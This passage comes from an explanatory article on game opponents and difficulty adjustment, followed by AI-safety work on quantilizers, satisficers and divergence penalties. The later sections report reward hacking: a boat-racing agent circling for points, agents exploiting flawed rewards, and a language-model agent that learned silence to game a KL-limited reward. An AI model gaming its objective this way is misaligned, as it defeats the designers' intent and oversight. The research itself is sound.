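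MLMove imitates professionals as a group, but Smid, van der Putten and Plaat (2025) built an opponent that imitates the person playing against it. For *Mirror Mode in Fire Emblem*, they made a simplified version of *Fire Emblem Heroes*, a Nintendo strategy game in which two teams of four units take turns on a small grid.

Each participant in the main group first played five rounds against a scripted enemy that attacked whenever it could. An agent then learned from those rounds in three ways:

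- It learned by imitation from the player's recorded moves.
- A second network learned to tell the agent's moves from the player's, and the agent earned a reward for fooling it.
- The agent also earned rewards for defeating units and winning.

The second network is another automatic judge. Because it keeps learning along with the agent, it is harder to exploit than a fixed one.

Twelve experienced players took part. On a later day, six played against an agent trained on their own games, and the other six, the control group, against one trained on somebody else's. The agents moved about as much as the players they had learned from but rarely attacked. This may be because the scripted enemy was so strong that players often had to retreat, and the agents learned to retreat too.

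When asked what had changed, three of the six players in the main group described their own habits. One recognized a tendency to leave the magic unit unprotected. But a player in the control group also said the enemy had used the player's own strategy, "but less smart executed", although it had learned from someone else. Retreating is common enough that people can see themselves in another person's play. Luo and colleagues' 2026 survey still lists validated models of players among the less established parts of game AI.

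Smid and colleagues say that Mirror Mode increased satisfaction, but their evidence is weak. On a questionnaire with a maximum of 45 points, the average rose by 3.3 points in the main group and 3.0 in the control group. Neither rise was statistically significant (p = 0.26 and 0.11). Pooling all twelve players gives a p-value of about 0.05, so there may be a real effect. But imitation may not be the cause, because everyone played the scripted enemy first and players found the new one less challenging. Whether the agent copied the player or a stranger made practically no difference (p = 0.92).

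### Human-likeness and enjoyment

There is some evidence that people enjoy playing against human-like bots. In an earlier experiment that Hingston describes, players of a shooter game found bots trained on human play more human-like and more fun than the standard scripted ones. The trained bots were also more challenging, which could partly explain why players enjoyed them more.

Merely believing that an opponent is human can have a similar effect. Hingston reports a study of the role-playing game *Neverwinter Nights* in which all participants played against the computer, but the researchers convinced one group that their opponents were people. That group enjoyed the game more and felt more immersed. A studio could therefore make a bot more enjoyable by lying about what it is. Milani and colleagues wanted to avoid such deception, so they asked about realistic movement and not about who was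 in control.

Telling players the truth can also affect their judgement, as it did for at least one of Allie's opponents. Players who are busy with the game may hardly notice how a bot moves. Durst and colleagues had experts play with and against their bots, but the results were inconclusive because the experts were too engrossed to evaluate anyone's movement. Small flaws that a judge would spot in a video may matter little to an opponent. A bot that passes as a professional could also be far too strong for a beginner.

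Milani and colleagues suggest building agents around different beliefs about what looks human and letting players choose among them. A player who thinks people move smoothly could choose an opponent that moves smoothly, and might enjoy the game more even if that belief is wrong.

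## Experiments and records on difficulty adjusted to the player

Studios can also use dynamic difficulty adjustment, which adapts a game's difficulty to its players without training a better opponent, for example by giving them more supplies, dealing an easier puzzle or matching them with weaker rivals. Some games that use it are popular enough for studios to test it on very large numbers of people. These tests mostly measure how much people play, which developers call engagement, and seldom how much they enjoy it.

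### Hamlet's control loop

These systems run a loop. They measure how the player is doing, compare that with a target, change something in the game and measure again. Hunicke and Chapman, in *AI for Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment in Games*, describe an early example called Hamlet, which they built into the engine of the shooter *Half-Life*. It borrows from inventory theory, the mathematics that businesses use to avoid running out of stock. Here the stock is the player's health, and enemies use it up:

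1. Record the damage the player takes each second, and work out its mean μ and standard deviation σ.
2. Estimate the total damage over the next t seconds. If hits are independent of each other, the total roughly follows a bell curve with mean tμ and standard deviation σ√t.
3. Work out the probability that this total will exceed the player's remaining health z.
4. If the player keeps heading for such a shortfall, make the game easier and go back to step 1.

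The probability in step 3 is

1 − Φ((z − tμ) / (σ√t))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Suppose a player with 45 health points loses 2 points a second on average, with a standard deviation of 5. The chance of running out within 20 seconds is 41%. A health pack worth 15 points lowers it to 19%. The assumption that hits are independent is crude, since damage in a gunfight tends to come in bursts.

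Hunicke and Chapman distinguish two ways to help the player. A reactive change affects enemies that are already fighting, for instance by making their aim worse. It works at once, but the player may notice an enemy's behavior suddenly change. A proactive change affects enemies that haven't appeared yet or the supplies they will carry. Players are less likely to notice it, but its effect is harder to predict.

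Hamlet's Comfort Zone policy aims to keep the player at about 50% health, with occasional dips to 25% and peaks of 75%. Its Discomfort Zone policy, meant for experienced players, aims to keep them at 15 or 20% most of the time. Both targets are Hunicke and Chapman's guesses about what makes a fight exciting. They planned to check these guesses with heart-rate monitors, and would have counted the system a success if players survived longer while staying equally aroused, but their paper has no results from players.

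### Bots in PUBG

*PUBG: Battlegrounds* drops dozens of players onto one map, where they fight to be the last alive. Beginners tended to die early and give up. In 2020 the developers added computer-controlled players to some matches to give beginners opponents they could beat. The University of Florida's *Video game AI opponents boost play time, gaming with friends* (July 2026) reports that this increased playing time by about 50% and team play by about 28%.

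Those figures come from *Interlopers or Catalysts?*, by Zhechao Yang, Qili Wang and Liangfei Qiu, in *Information Systems Research*. Yang and colleagues followed 3,798 players of the PC version from December 2019 to early August 2020. Some switched to matches with bots after the change, while the comparison group played only all-human matches. They compared how each group's weekly play changed, using a method called difference-in-differences, which removes the effects of lasting differences between players and of anything that affected everyone in the same week.

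George Mason University's *Fake it until they make it* (2026) reports that players who met bots spent 49.3% more time in the game and played 16.7% more matches. They spent 27.7% more time playing with friends but played only 8.8% more matches with them.

These percentages are unreliable. They seem to be coefficients from a regression on log(y + 1), where y is the amount of play and the 1 is added because zero has no logarithm. Yang and colleagues warn in the *Online Appendices for “Interlopers or Catalysts?”* against reading such coefficients as percentages when many values are zero. A method that can handle zeros gave increases of 78.1% in matches and 82.9% in matches with friends. The gain was about a quarter of a match and two and a half minutes per player per week, which can be a large percentage because the average player in the sample hardly played.

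Yang and colleagues split the players by how many opponents they had eliminated per match before the change. Both halves played more afterward, but the effect on playing time was about 30% larger, on the logarithmic scale, for the weaker half. Yang suggests that bots keep beginners in the game until they become worthy opponents for everyone else, though the data cover only a few months after the change.

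The proposed explanation is that bots make players more confident. Players can't tell bots from people during a match, so they take an easy win as a sign of their own skill, which makes them keep playing and feel useful to their friends. The evidence for this is indirect. Yang and colleagues measured confidence by the average distance from which a player eliminated opponents, which rose, but it could have risen simply because the new targets were easier to hit. The University of Florida describes the bots as only slightly worse than the average person, yet the bots made their kills from an average of 2.7 metres, and 92.5% of the players in the sample made theirs from further away.

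Yang and colleagues also interviewed ten players, who all said they would be more inclined to keep playing after several matches with eliminations than after several without. This is unsurprising, and it would be true whether or not confidence was the reason.

### Did the bots cause the increase?

Players partly sorted themselves into the two groups, because anyone who disliked bots could choose a mode without them. One interviewee liked to switch to bot matches after a losing streak, as someone who wants to keep playing would. The players who later met bots had already been playing about a third more than the others.

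Yang and colleagues matched players with similar earlier habits, and the estimates barely changed. But matching can't remove differences that the data don't record. According to their sensitivity analysis, a hidden factor that raised a player's odds of entering bot matches by 80% could account for the whole gain in playing time. Being in the mood for the game might be such a factor.

Part of the increase also comes from how the bot group is defined. A player joins the group in the week of their first bot match, so everyone in it must have played that week. The share of matches played with friends rose by 33 percentage points that week but was only 8 to 11 points higher in the following eight weeks.

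The pandemic also complicates the findings because the bots arrived in the same spring as the lockdowns. The main analysis controls for week-to-week changes that affected everyone. When Yang and colleagues used the number of US Covid cases in place of these controls, the coefficient for playing time fell from about 0.5 to 0.28, so its size depends heavily on how time is modeled.

The bots probably had some effect, since the two groups' habits moved in parallel before the first bot match and the difference lasted for at least two months. But the 50% is not a good estimate of that effect, because the developers did not assign players to bot matches at random.

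### Choosing puzzles to keep people playing

Electronic Arts did use random assignment. *Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment for Maximized Engagement in Digital Games* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2017) describes a system for one of the company's match-three games, in which the player swaps neighbouring pieces to line up three of the same colour. The game has more than 200 levels, and a player must win each one to unlock the next.

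Hamlet reacts to trouble a few seconds ahead. Xue and colleagues wanted to choose difficulties that would maximize the total number of rounds a person plays before quitting for good. They described a player's progress by the level k and the number of the current attempt t. The expected number of rounds from that point on is

R(k, t) = 1 + w(1 − a) × R(k + 1, 1) + (1 − w)(1 − b) × R(k, t + 1)

The 1 stands for the round about to start. The player wins it with probability w and moves up a level, or loses and tries again. The player may instead quit, with probability a after a win and b after a loss. Xue and colleagues estimated a and b for every level and attempt from past players, counting anyone who stayed away for seven days as having quit.

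They solved this by dynamic programming, working backwards from the end states, whose values are known. Finishing the game is worth 0 because there is nothing left to play, and they set the value of a 30th attempt at 1. From these values the program computes the best difficulty for the states just before them, and continues back to the first attempt at level 1.

The formula is linear in w, so the best win rate is always the highest or lowest available. Suppose a player who doesn't quit can expect 100 more rounds after a win and 102 after a loss, because a loss leaves one more level to get through. If 2% of players quit after a win and 5% after a loss, the expected number of further rounds is 98 after a win and 96.9 after a loss, so the program picks the easiest board. If only 3% quit after a loss, the expected number after a loss rises to 98.9, and the program picks the hardest board. On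 the last level it always picks the hardest board, because a win ends the game.

Nothing in this calculation favours an even challenge. It also assumes that quitting depends on whether the player won and not on how easy the board was, which excludes the possibility that an easy win is more boring than a hard one.

To change the difficulty, the system picks the board's starting layout from 100 possibilities. On one level, players won 75% of the time with the easiest layout and 15% with the hardest. The test gave some players layouts chosen by the program and the rest random ones, with these gains for the first group:

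| Phase | Share of players with adjustment | Rounds, iOS | Rounds, Android | Time, iOS | Time, Android |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (about a month) | 10% | +4.4% | +4.5% | +4.4% | +4.8% |
| 2 (about a month) | 40% | +7.0% | +7.9% | +7.9% | +9.0% |
| 3 (about four months) | 70% | +7.2% | +6.3% | +8.0% | +7.3% |

The random assignment makes this much better evidence of cause than the PUBG data. Xue and colleagues attribute the weaker start to a lack of data about the new game. However, they compared the program only with random layouts, so if it mostly chose easy boards, giving everyone easy boards might have worked just as well. They mention that when the program kept recommending an easier setting for a level, the designers knew to make that level easier for everyone.

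### Activision's tests of looser matching

In an online shooter, how hard a match is for a player depends mostly on the other people in it. *Call of Duty* groups players partly by skill, though a good connection and a short wait count for more. Many fans have complained for years about the use of skill. The publisher, Activision, defends it in its *Matchmaking Series* (2024), which includes results from experiments.

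In early 2024 Activision loosened the skill rules for half of the North American players of *Modern Warfare III*, without removing them, and left the other half alone. After a month, it divided players into ten equal groups by skill:

- The share of players who came back within 14 days fell in the bottom nine groups and rose in the top one.
- Players in 80% of the population quit matches more often, and only the top 10% quit noticeably less.
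- One-sided matches became more common for everyone.
- The weakest 20 to 30% made fewer kills per minute, while the top 10% made more.

Activision concedes that the change in returning players may look small but expects it to compound. In its account, if the weakest players leave, the next weakest start losing and leave too, until only the best are left. A month-long test can't confirm this forecast.

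Activision also tried stricter matching. Quitting fell for 90% of players, but strong players had a worse time. The company decided against the change, so it was evidently not trying to make matches as even as possible.

Activision has an interest in these results because it sells the game and was defending a disputed practice, and it chose which tests to publish. It admits that it has no direct measure of fun. It relies on how long people keep playing, how often they quit, match results and player surveys, and it reports that people who quit less tend to say they are having more fun. Still, the finding that the best players preferred looser matching is awkward for the company, which makes the results a little easier to believe.

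### Do players want an even contest?

Both sets of results fit the simple explanation that people like to win at least as well as they fit the theory of flow, in which people most enjoy a challenge that matches their skill. Beginners in *PUBG* stayed when they had weak bots to shoot. *Call of Duty*'s best players came back more often when they had weaker people to shoot, although their matches were less even. In a *Call of Duty* title with stricter matching, the weakest tenth of players lost less often but were still far from an even contest. They finished in the bottom half about 75% of the time, compared with nearly 90% in a title with little skill matching.

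Cutting and colleagues asked board-game players directly about their enjoyment and found that they did not enjoy a balanced opponent significantly more than an unbalanced one.

One reason may be that the difficulty a system controls differs from the difficulty a player feels. In *Atari Games Challenge*, Jarma Montoya, Manca and colleagues (2026) define objective difficulty as the player's probability of failing a task, and subjective difficulty as the player's own view of how it went, which researchers can learn only by asking. They note that very few studies have looked at how the two are related. In their pilot, 19 students played three old Atari games at three settings each and rated the challenge after every two-minute trial. One aim was to find out whether a harder setting directly affects how people feel or does so only by lowering their scores.

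Chance alone can give players good reason to feel that the game is against them, even if they have a 50% chance of winning every match. Activision points out that in five such matches, about 3% of players will lose all five. Among a million players, that is more than 30,000 people.

### What the system maximizes

The main criticism of these systems is that an easier board or a weaker rival, which a player may take as kindness, can serve another goal, such as keeping people online longer or getting them to spend more. Electronic Arts' system openly maximized the number of rounds played. It counted a fifth attempt at the same level as much as a first attempt at a new one, so it could not distinguish a player who was enjoying the game from one who was stuck.

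The same method could maximize spending instead of rounds played if the 1 for each round in the formula for R were replaced with the amount the player is expected to spend during that round. Xue and colleagues didn't do this, and they found no significant effect on revenue, perhaps because the players their system kept were unlikely to spend much. Ascarza, Netzer and Runge (2025) study retention and spending together in *Personalized game design for improved user retention and monetization in freemium games*, which calls difficulty one of the most significant levers available to game companies. Columbia Business School's summary of that research, *Easier Games More Revenue*, advises companies to make games easier for players at risk of leaving and to put engagement ahead of immediate revenue.

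Engagement-optimized matchmaking applies the same idea to human opponents. It pairs people so that as many as possible keep playing, which can mean avoiding an even match. *Matchmaking Strategies for Maximizing Player Engagement in Video Games* studies this problem. Suppose Ann has lost several matches in a row. She has a 10% chance of quitting after another loss and a 2% chance after a win. Ben has a 3% chance either way. In an even match, the expected number of players lost is 0.06 + 0.03 = 0.09. If Ann has an 80% chance of winning, it falls to 0.036 + 0.03 = 0.066. A system that maximizes engagement would therefore choose the uneven match, and Ben would probably lose without knowing that the match was chosen to favor Ann.

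Activision says the skill ratings in its matchmaking use only performance in matches and ignore how long someone has played. Spending is not among the factors it lists, and it says it divides players into teams to make the result as unpredictable as possible. It also argues that keeping weaker players benefits everyone, because if they left, only a shrinking pool of experts would remain. If this description is accurate, which players can't verify, the system doesn't arrange for anyone to lose. But Activision decides how strict the rules should be largely by whether people come back and whether they quit, so engagement still influences the matches.

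Teaching software has a similar problem. Tripathi and Kapralos (2026), in *AI-Enabled Serious Games*, review training systems since 1969 and conclude that dynamic difficulty adjustment "optimizes engagement more than learning". It responds quickly to scores and completion times but doesn't detect why a learner is struggling, so a system that makes exercises easier after every mistake can keep a student busy without teaching them much.

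### Telling the players

Studios often keep the adjustment secret. Xue and colleagues required it to be invisible, because players who notice that the game has become easier feel less proud of winning. Similarly, Yang told George Mason University that beating an obviously artificial opponent may feel less valuable. Activision did not tell players about its 2024 test, according to Video Games Chronicle's *Removing skill-based matchmaking leads to a drop in players, Activision study suggests* (2024).

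Hiding difficulty adjustment may be good for a player's confidence, but it works by giving them a false idea of how well they are playing. *PUBG* is more open about its bots. Players knew that some matches contained them, and although they couldn't recognize the bots during play, they could look up afterwards which opponents had been bots. Several interviewees knew all this and still enjoyed those matches. A studio may therefore be able to tell players that it adjusts the difficulty without pointing out every instance.

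A game can also let players choose how closely they are matched by skill. In *Call of Duty Matchmaking Intel* (2024), Activision argued against offering a playlist that ignored skill, because weak and average players would avoid it and leave the experts to play each other. A year later, under pressure from the rival shooter *Battlefield 6*, it changed course, as GamesRadar+ reported in *Activision finally gives in and confirms Call of Duty Black Ops 7*. Pure Xbox's *Call Of Duty Dev Clarifies Skill-Based Matchmaking Options In Black Ops 7* (2025) reports that at launch most playlists were "Open", with skill "minimally considered", and one was "Standard", where skill was an important factor. Players could tell from the labels roughly what kind of match they were joining, but not how much skill counted in either. It isn't clear whether the weaker players then left, as the 2024 test would predict.

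## Quantilizers and other designs for agents that do not maximize

Most of the agents described so far maximize something, such as the chance of winning, closeness to a draw or a sum of style terms. Researchers in AI safety have asked whether an agent needs to maximize at all. Any goal a designer writes down leaves something out, and the omission tends to matter more the harder an agent pursues the goal. *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) mentions an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game *CoastRunners* for points. It drove in a small circle to hit the same boost over and over and never finished the race.

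### Satisficing

In the 1950s the economist Herbert Simon introduced the word "satisficing" for the way people often make decisions, looking through their options only until they find one that is good enough. A satisficing chess program might accept any move that leaves it with an expected score of at least 50%.

A satisficer accepts any option that meets its threshold, so it has no reason to prefer a modest move to a crushing attack if both qualify. Stuart Armstrong, who works on AI safety, argued that a satisficer may even want to become a maximizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of work by Jessica Taylor at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, similarly suggests that a satisficer might build a maximizer, because maximizing is a very effective way to meet a threshold. For example, a chess program that has to score at least 50% could do so by passing every decision to Stockfish.

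### A modest target doesn't limit effort

A designer can give an agent a modest target, limit how hard it searches, or keep it close to behaviour that people trust. Minibal has the modest target of values near zero, but it searches as thoroughly as ordinary minimax. AlphaDDA1 searches less when it is ahead. piKL keeps the agent close to human play.

A modest target can still reward unlimited effort. Suppose an agent's reward is −S², where S is the final score, so a tie earns 0 and any other result earns less. Its average reward is

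−(mean of S)² − (variance of S)

An agent whose wins and losses already cancel out has a mean score of zero, but it can still increase its reward by reducing the variance. Much of the variance comes from the opponent's choices, so the agent benefits from anything that makes those choices matter less. In chess, it would steer toward positions where neither side has a realistic chance of winning. An agent with more options might stop the opponent from moving at all, which would make the tie certain. Any further reduction in variance increases the reward, so the agent always has an incentive to seek more certainty.

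A related proposal gives an agent diminishing returns, so that each further unit of reward adds less utility and the agent avoids gambles. But such an agent can still maximize its expected utility, as one of the proposal's supporters notes in a comment on Forethought's newsletter.

### How a quantilizer works

Taylor's quantilizer limits how hard an agent optimizes by using trusted behaviour. It needs a base distribution, such as the probability that a person would choose each action, and an estimate of each action's value. To choose a move, it does the following:

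1. Rank the moves from best to worst.
2. Go down the list, adding up the human probabilities until they reach q.
3. Discard everything below that point, including any part of the last move's probability that goes over q.
4. Divide the remaining probabilities by q, so that they add up to 1, and draw a move at random.

The table shows this for four moves. The last row covers the case where move A also has a penalty of 1 that its value does not include.

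| Move | Value | People | q = 0.5 | q = 0.25 | q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 10% | 20% | 40% | 100% |
| B | 0.6 | 30% | 60% | 60% | 0% |
| C | 0.5 | 40% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| D | 0.1 | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average value | | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| Average value minus hidden cost | | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.32 | −0.10 |

At q = 0.25, the quantilizer keeps all of move A's 10 percentage points and 15 of move B's 30. Dividing by 0.25 gives probabilities of 40% for A and 60% for B.

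Several moves may have the same value at the cut-off, for instance if they all lead to a draw. Carey lets the designer rank these moves in any order. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) instead splits the available probability among them in proportion to their base probabilities.

Step 4 divides by q, so no action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it is among people. The same limit applies to the average of any hidden cost that is never negative, and the designer doesn't need to know what the cost is. In the example, people incur the hidden cost 10% of the time, the 0.25-quantilizer 40% of the time and a maximizer every time. According to MIRI, Taylor also showed that a quantilizer is the best strategy among those that limit costs in this way.

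*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to taking an apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. A random choice is very likely safe, but an agent that optimizes as hard as possible might choose only among bad apples.

The limit is less reassuring for disasters. If people take a ruinous action once in 1,000 decisions, a 0.01-quantilizer may take it once in ten. A smaller q makes the agent more effective but loosens the limit. In the table, q = 0.5 gives the best result after the hidden cost, but a designer who doesn't know the cost can't work out which q is best.

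MIRI argues that a quantilizer can avoid the objection that it might build a maximizer, because handing over control to one would be a bizarre action under the base distribution. Whether it would be bizarre depends on the data. Some people secretly use engines in online chess, and if 2% of the recorded moves came from engines, a 0.02-quantilizer might play only engine moves.

### Carey's tests

Carey worked out when quantilizing gives the best guarantee. An agent's true performance is its stated reward plus whatever the designer left out. If k is the average hidden cost of the human demonstrations, and the omissions can only make things worse, a quantilizer's performance is at least

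average stated reward − k/q

For q = 0.25 in the table, this is 0.72 − 0.1/0.25 = 0.32, exactly what the agent gets. With a suitable q, no other strategy has a better guarantee in this case. If the omissions could instead include large benefits but only limited harms, pure imitation or pure maximization has the better guarantee. If both the benefits and the harms could be unlimited, only imitation has any guarantee.

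Carey then tested quantilizers on three tasks with flawed rewards:

- In Mountain Car, a car in a valley has to reach a finish line, but the reward is for being far to the right. The maximizer parked on the right-hand hill.
- In Hopper, a simulated robot has to move forward, but the reward is for leaning forward. The maximizer fell over.
- In Video Pinball, the reward is the score, but the designer doesn't want the player to trap the ball between two bumpers. The maximizer trapped it.

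For each task, Carey took recordings of people playing, ranked them by the flawed reward and trained networks to imitate only the top fraction. These quantilizers did better than the maximizer on all three tasks, but only the 0.01-quantilizer on Hopper was clearly better than a network that imitated all the recordings. On the other two tasks, quantilizing was somewhat worse than plain imitation, although the paper's abstract says it outperformed the baselines on these tasks.

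The quantilizer should have done best on Video Pinball, the only task for which the theory gave a guarantee. Lack of data may explain why it didn't. Carey had 3,835 recordings for Hopper but only 380 pinball games, and the top 1% of those is about four games.

### Many moves in a game

MIRI warns in its summary that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and also when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. One difficulty in long games is that the increases in probability multiply. A 0.25-quantilizer can make any single move up to 4 times as likely as it is among people. If it chooses 40 moves separately, it can make a whole line of play up to 4⁴⁰ (about 10²⁴) times as likely, so the bound restricts it very little.

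Keeping the limit at 4 for the whole game would require a q of about 0.966 at each move, so the agent would discard only the worst 3.4% of human play at each move. That might still make an imitator noticeably stronger, since rare blunders decide so many games.

For single moves, a programmer could use existing tools, taking the probabilities from Maia-3 and the values from Stockfish. A simpler method is to draw four moves from the human policy and play the best of them. A move can be played only if it is drawn, so no move can become more than 4 times as likely as it is among people. This method would play the example's four moves 34%, 53%, 13% and 0.2% of the time, with an average value of 0.69.

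Training an agent to quantilize over long plans is harder. According to the comment on Forethought's newsletter, how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

### What a KL penalty allows

piKL's penalty doesn't put a cap on any single action. In the four-move example with λ = 0.2, it gives the moves 44%, 30%, 24% and 2%. The average value is 0.70, close to the 0.25-quantilizer's 0.72. But suppose an error in the value function raises move A's value from 0.9 to 2. The agent with the KL penalty now plays A 99.5% of the time. The quantilizer still plays it 40% of the time, because only the order of the values matters.

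A fixed limit on an agent's KL divergence from its base distribution doesn't cap how many times more likely a single action can become. A 0.25-quantilizer's divergence is at most log 4, or 1.39 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Another agent with the same limit could take an action that has a one-in-a-million chance under the base distribution and play it 10% of the time, with a divergence of only 1.06 nats. The quantilizer would play it at most four times in a million.

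### When the anchor only imitates people

An anchor policy that imitates people can't always predict what they would do, and *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) showed how this can defeat a KL penalty. In an unfamiliar situation, a careful imitator can't rule out actions that no person would take, so it has to give them some probability. An agent trained for reward can seek out those actions while incurring only a small penalty.

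Their proof uses an ideal imitator that considers every computer program as a possible explanation of human behaviour and gives shorter programs more weight. Suppose one program predicts people well, and a slightly longer one behaves identically until some new event, then starts maximizing reward. Both programs fit all data from before the event equally well. If the extra instructions take 20 bits, the longer program's weight stays at about a millionth of the shorter one's until the event.

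When the event occurs, an agent can follow the longer program for a total penalty of about 20 bits, or 14 nats, however long it continues. The people who produced the data may never have behaved that way. More data hardly helps, because there is nearly always some simple event that hasn't happened yet.

Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an open language model. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral played the student. The agent earned more reward when another program rated the student's replies as more positive. The agent could depart from Mixtral's own predictions by at most 10 or 20 nats in total per conversation.

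The agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, and the agent's silence left room for many such replies. Most of the KL divergence came at the start. After a few silent turns, Mixtral predicted more silence, so continuing added almost none. When allowed 20 nats, the agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies.

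A budget of 10 nats is enough to raise an event's probability from 1 in 22,000 to 1. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 would go like this, which suggests that the agent was much further from people than from Mixtral. When another language model compared the transcripts, it preferred Mixtral's own teacher to the 10-nat agent 85% of the time and to the 20-nat agent 89% of the time.

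The experiment was small, with three runs at 20 nats and four at 10. The researchers discarded one of the four because that agent had learned too little. They also say the experiment doesn't directly confirm the theorem, since Mixtral isn't an ideal imitator and the high reward for silence isn't what makes it simple. But it shows that a fairly tight KL limit can permit behaviour that people would find strange.

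A quantilizer has the same weakness if its base distribution comes from an imitator, because the cap then applies to the imitator's probabilities. *Embedded Agency* raises the question of where trusted distributions come from. Chen and colleagues had a related problem in Go when their network scored moves that people never play, and they fixed it by adding random moves to its training.

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues suggest a more pessimistic imitator, which keeps all the plausible explanations of the human data and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three explanations give an action 5%, 2% and 0%, the imitator gives it 0%, and an agent with a finite KL divergence from the imitator will never take it. As long as the true human policy is among the explanations, the agent is at least as close to that policy as it is to the imitator.

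The imitator's probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the agent asks a person for help with the remaining probability. Nobody knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently for a large model. A game opponent also can't stop mid-match to ask for help, though it could fall back on a common move.

### Rare but enormous errors

The kind of error in the reward also matters. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treat an agent's reward as the sum of what the designer wants and an error. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They prove that if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are not very rare, an agent can earn arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL divergence from the base policy and without giving the designer anything of value.

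For example, suppose the chance that an action's error exceeds t is 1/t². The chance of an error above 10,000 is then one in 100 million. An agent that takes such an action once in 1,000 decisions raises its average reward by at least 10, with a KL divergence of only 0.01 nats. If it instead takes actions with errors above a million, once in 100,000 decisions, it gains the same 10 points with a divergence of 0.00015 nats. If the error is light-tailed, with a chance of e^(−t) of exceeding t, the same gain requires about 10 nats at either threshold.

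Light-tailed errors are much less dangerous. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the errors are also unrelated to what the designer wants, relaxing the penalty increases the true value without limit, provided that value has no upper bound.

Two reward models for training chatbots seemed to have light tails, although one plot was ambiguous. The researchers also searched for texts with unusually high rewards. Using the best one 1% of the time would have taken 13 nats and added less than 0.03 to the average reward. But they think errors in practice are probably related to quality, so the reassuring theorem may not apply.

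Heavy tails are a problem for satisficers as well. Kwa and colleagues considered an agent that picks at random among all actions above a threshold. As the threshold rises, nearly every action that passes does so because of a large error, and their average true value falls back to that of the base distribution. A quantilizer also picks at random above a threshold, set by q, so a very small q would bring no benefit in this case, though any harm would stay within the usual limit.

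Most game agents are safe from this failure because a win, draw or loss has a bounded value, and Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the problem. Bounded rewards don't prevent the failure that Cohen and colleagues found, which arises even when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

### Penalizing the situations an agent reaches

An agent can choose almost the same actions as people and still get very different results. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, trained a program to give insulin to simulated diabetes patients, with a reward that put too much weight on the cost of insulin. One resulting policy gave only slightly less insulin than a sensible base policy, but the patients' glucose levels went far outside the healthy range. Similarly, Allie without search predicted strong players' moves well but lost most of its games against them.

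Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compare how often two policies reach each combination of situation and action. They also replace the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence:

χ² = Σ μ(s, a)² / μ₀(s, a) − 1

Here μ(s, a) is the share of time the agent spends taking action a in situation s, and μ₀(s, a) is the same share for the base policy. This penalty rises much faster than the KL penalty when the agent favours a rare action. A 0.25-quantilizer making a single decision has a chi-squared divergence of at most 3. Another agent held to that limit could play the one-in-a-million action at most 0.17% of the time, compared with more than 10% under the matching KL limit.

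They proved a lower bound on the true reward. Let r be the correlation between the stated and true rewards when the base policy is in control. With each reward measured in its own standard deviations under that policy,

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × (gain in stated reward − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

If r = 0.8, χ² = 1 and the stated reward rises by 1, the true reward rises by at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent can find a policy with a positive bound.

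Laidlaw and colleagues tested this in five environments, with five runs for each method. These are the median true rewards, where higher is better:

| Environment | No penalty | Base policy | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on situations and actions | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −57,380 | −2,280 | −1,330 | −1,150 | −930 |
| Pandemic policy | −29.6 | −12.3 | −12.2 | −11.2 | −2.7 |
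| Insulin | −599,000 | −72,600 | −73,400 | −47,600 | −43,400 |
| Chatbot training | 9.2 | 16.4 | 16.8 | 16.9 | not tested |
| Watering tomatoes | 2.4 | 5.9 | 6.3 | 9.2 | 8.5 |

Without a penalty, every agent did worse than its base policy. In the traffic simulation, for example, self-driving cars rewarded for a high average speed blocked the ramps onto the highway, so traffic on the highway moved freely while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

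The new penalty did better than the usual one in every environment, but often the change to chi-squared was not the main reason. In the insulin simulation, a KL penalty on situations and actions scored −48,900, nearly as good as chi-squared. In the pandemic simulation, a KL penalty on situations alone did best, at −10.2. For chatbots, penalizing actions and penalizing situations are equivalent, and the difference between the scores of 16.8 and 16.9 is smaller than the variation between runs.

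The table also shows each method with the penalty weight that worked best. A designer who doesn't know the true reward couldn't choose the weight that way. Chi-squared worked well over a wider range of weights, which may be its main practical advantage.

### Aspiration-based agents

Jobst Heitzig and colleagues have developed agents that aim for a range of acceptable results instead of the highest one. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) applies that range to the average over possible outcomes. An agent that gets no extra reward for certainty has no reason to reduce the variance of its score, unlike the agent that aims for a tie in every game.

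With one criterion, such as the score, the basic idea works like this:

1. Work backwards from the end of the game to find the lowest and highest average score the agent could get after each action.
2. Choose an action whose range includes the target, or a random mixture of actions that gives the target on average.
3. After the opponent replies, set a new target at the same relative point in the new range.
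4. Repeat until the game ends.

Suppose the target is 0.5 and the agent chooses a move with a range of 0.3 to 0.8, so the target is 40% of the way up the range. The opponent has two equally likely replies, a strong one that changes the range to 0.1–0.7 and a weak one that changes it to 0.5–0.9. The new targets, 40% of the way up each range, are 0.34 and 0.66, which average 0.5.

This would suit a game opponent, because a player who finds the strong reply keeps some of the advantage. Minibal would steer back toward zero after either reply, which partly cancels out good play. But the agent needs an estimate of how likely each reply is, which Maia-3 could provide for a chess player of a given rating. If the player turned out to be stronger than the rating suggested, the agent would score below its target.

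With several criteria, such as the score and the length of the game, the achievable averages form a region instead of a range. The agent has to keep its target inside that region.

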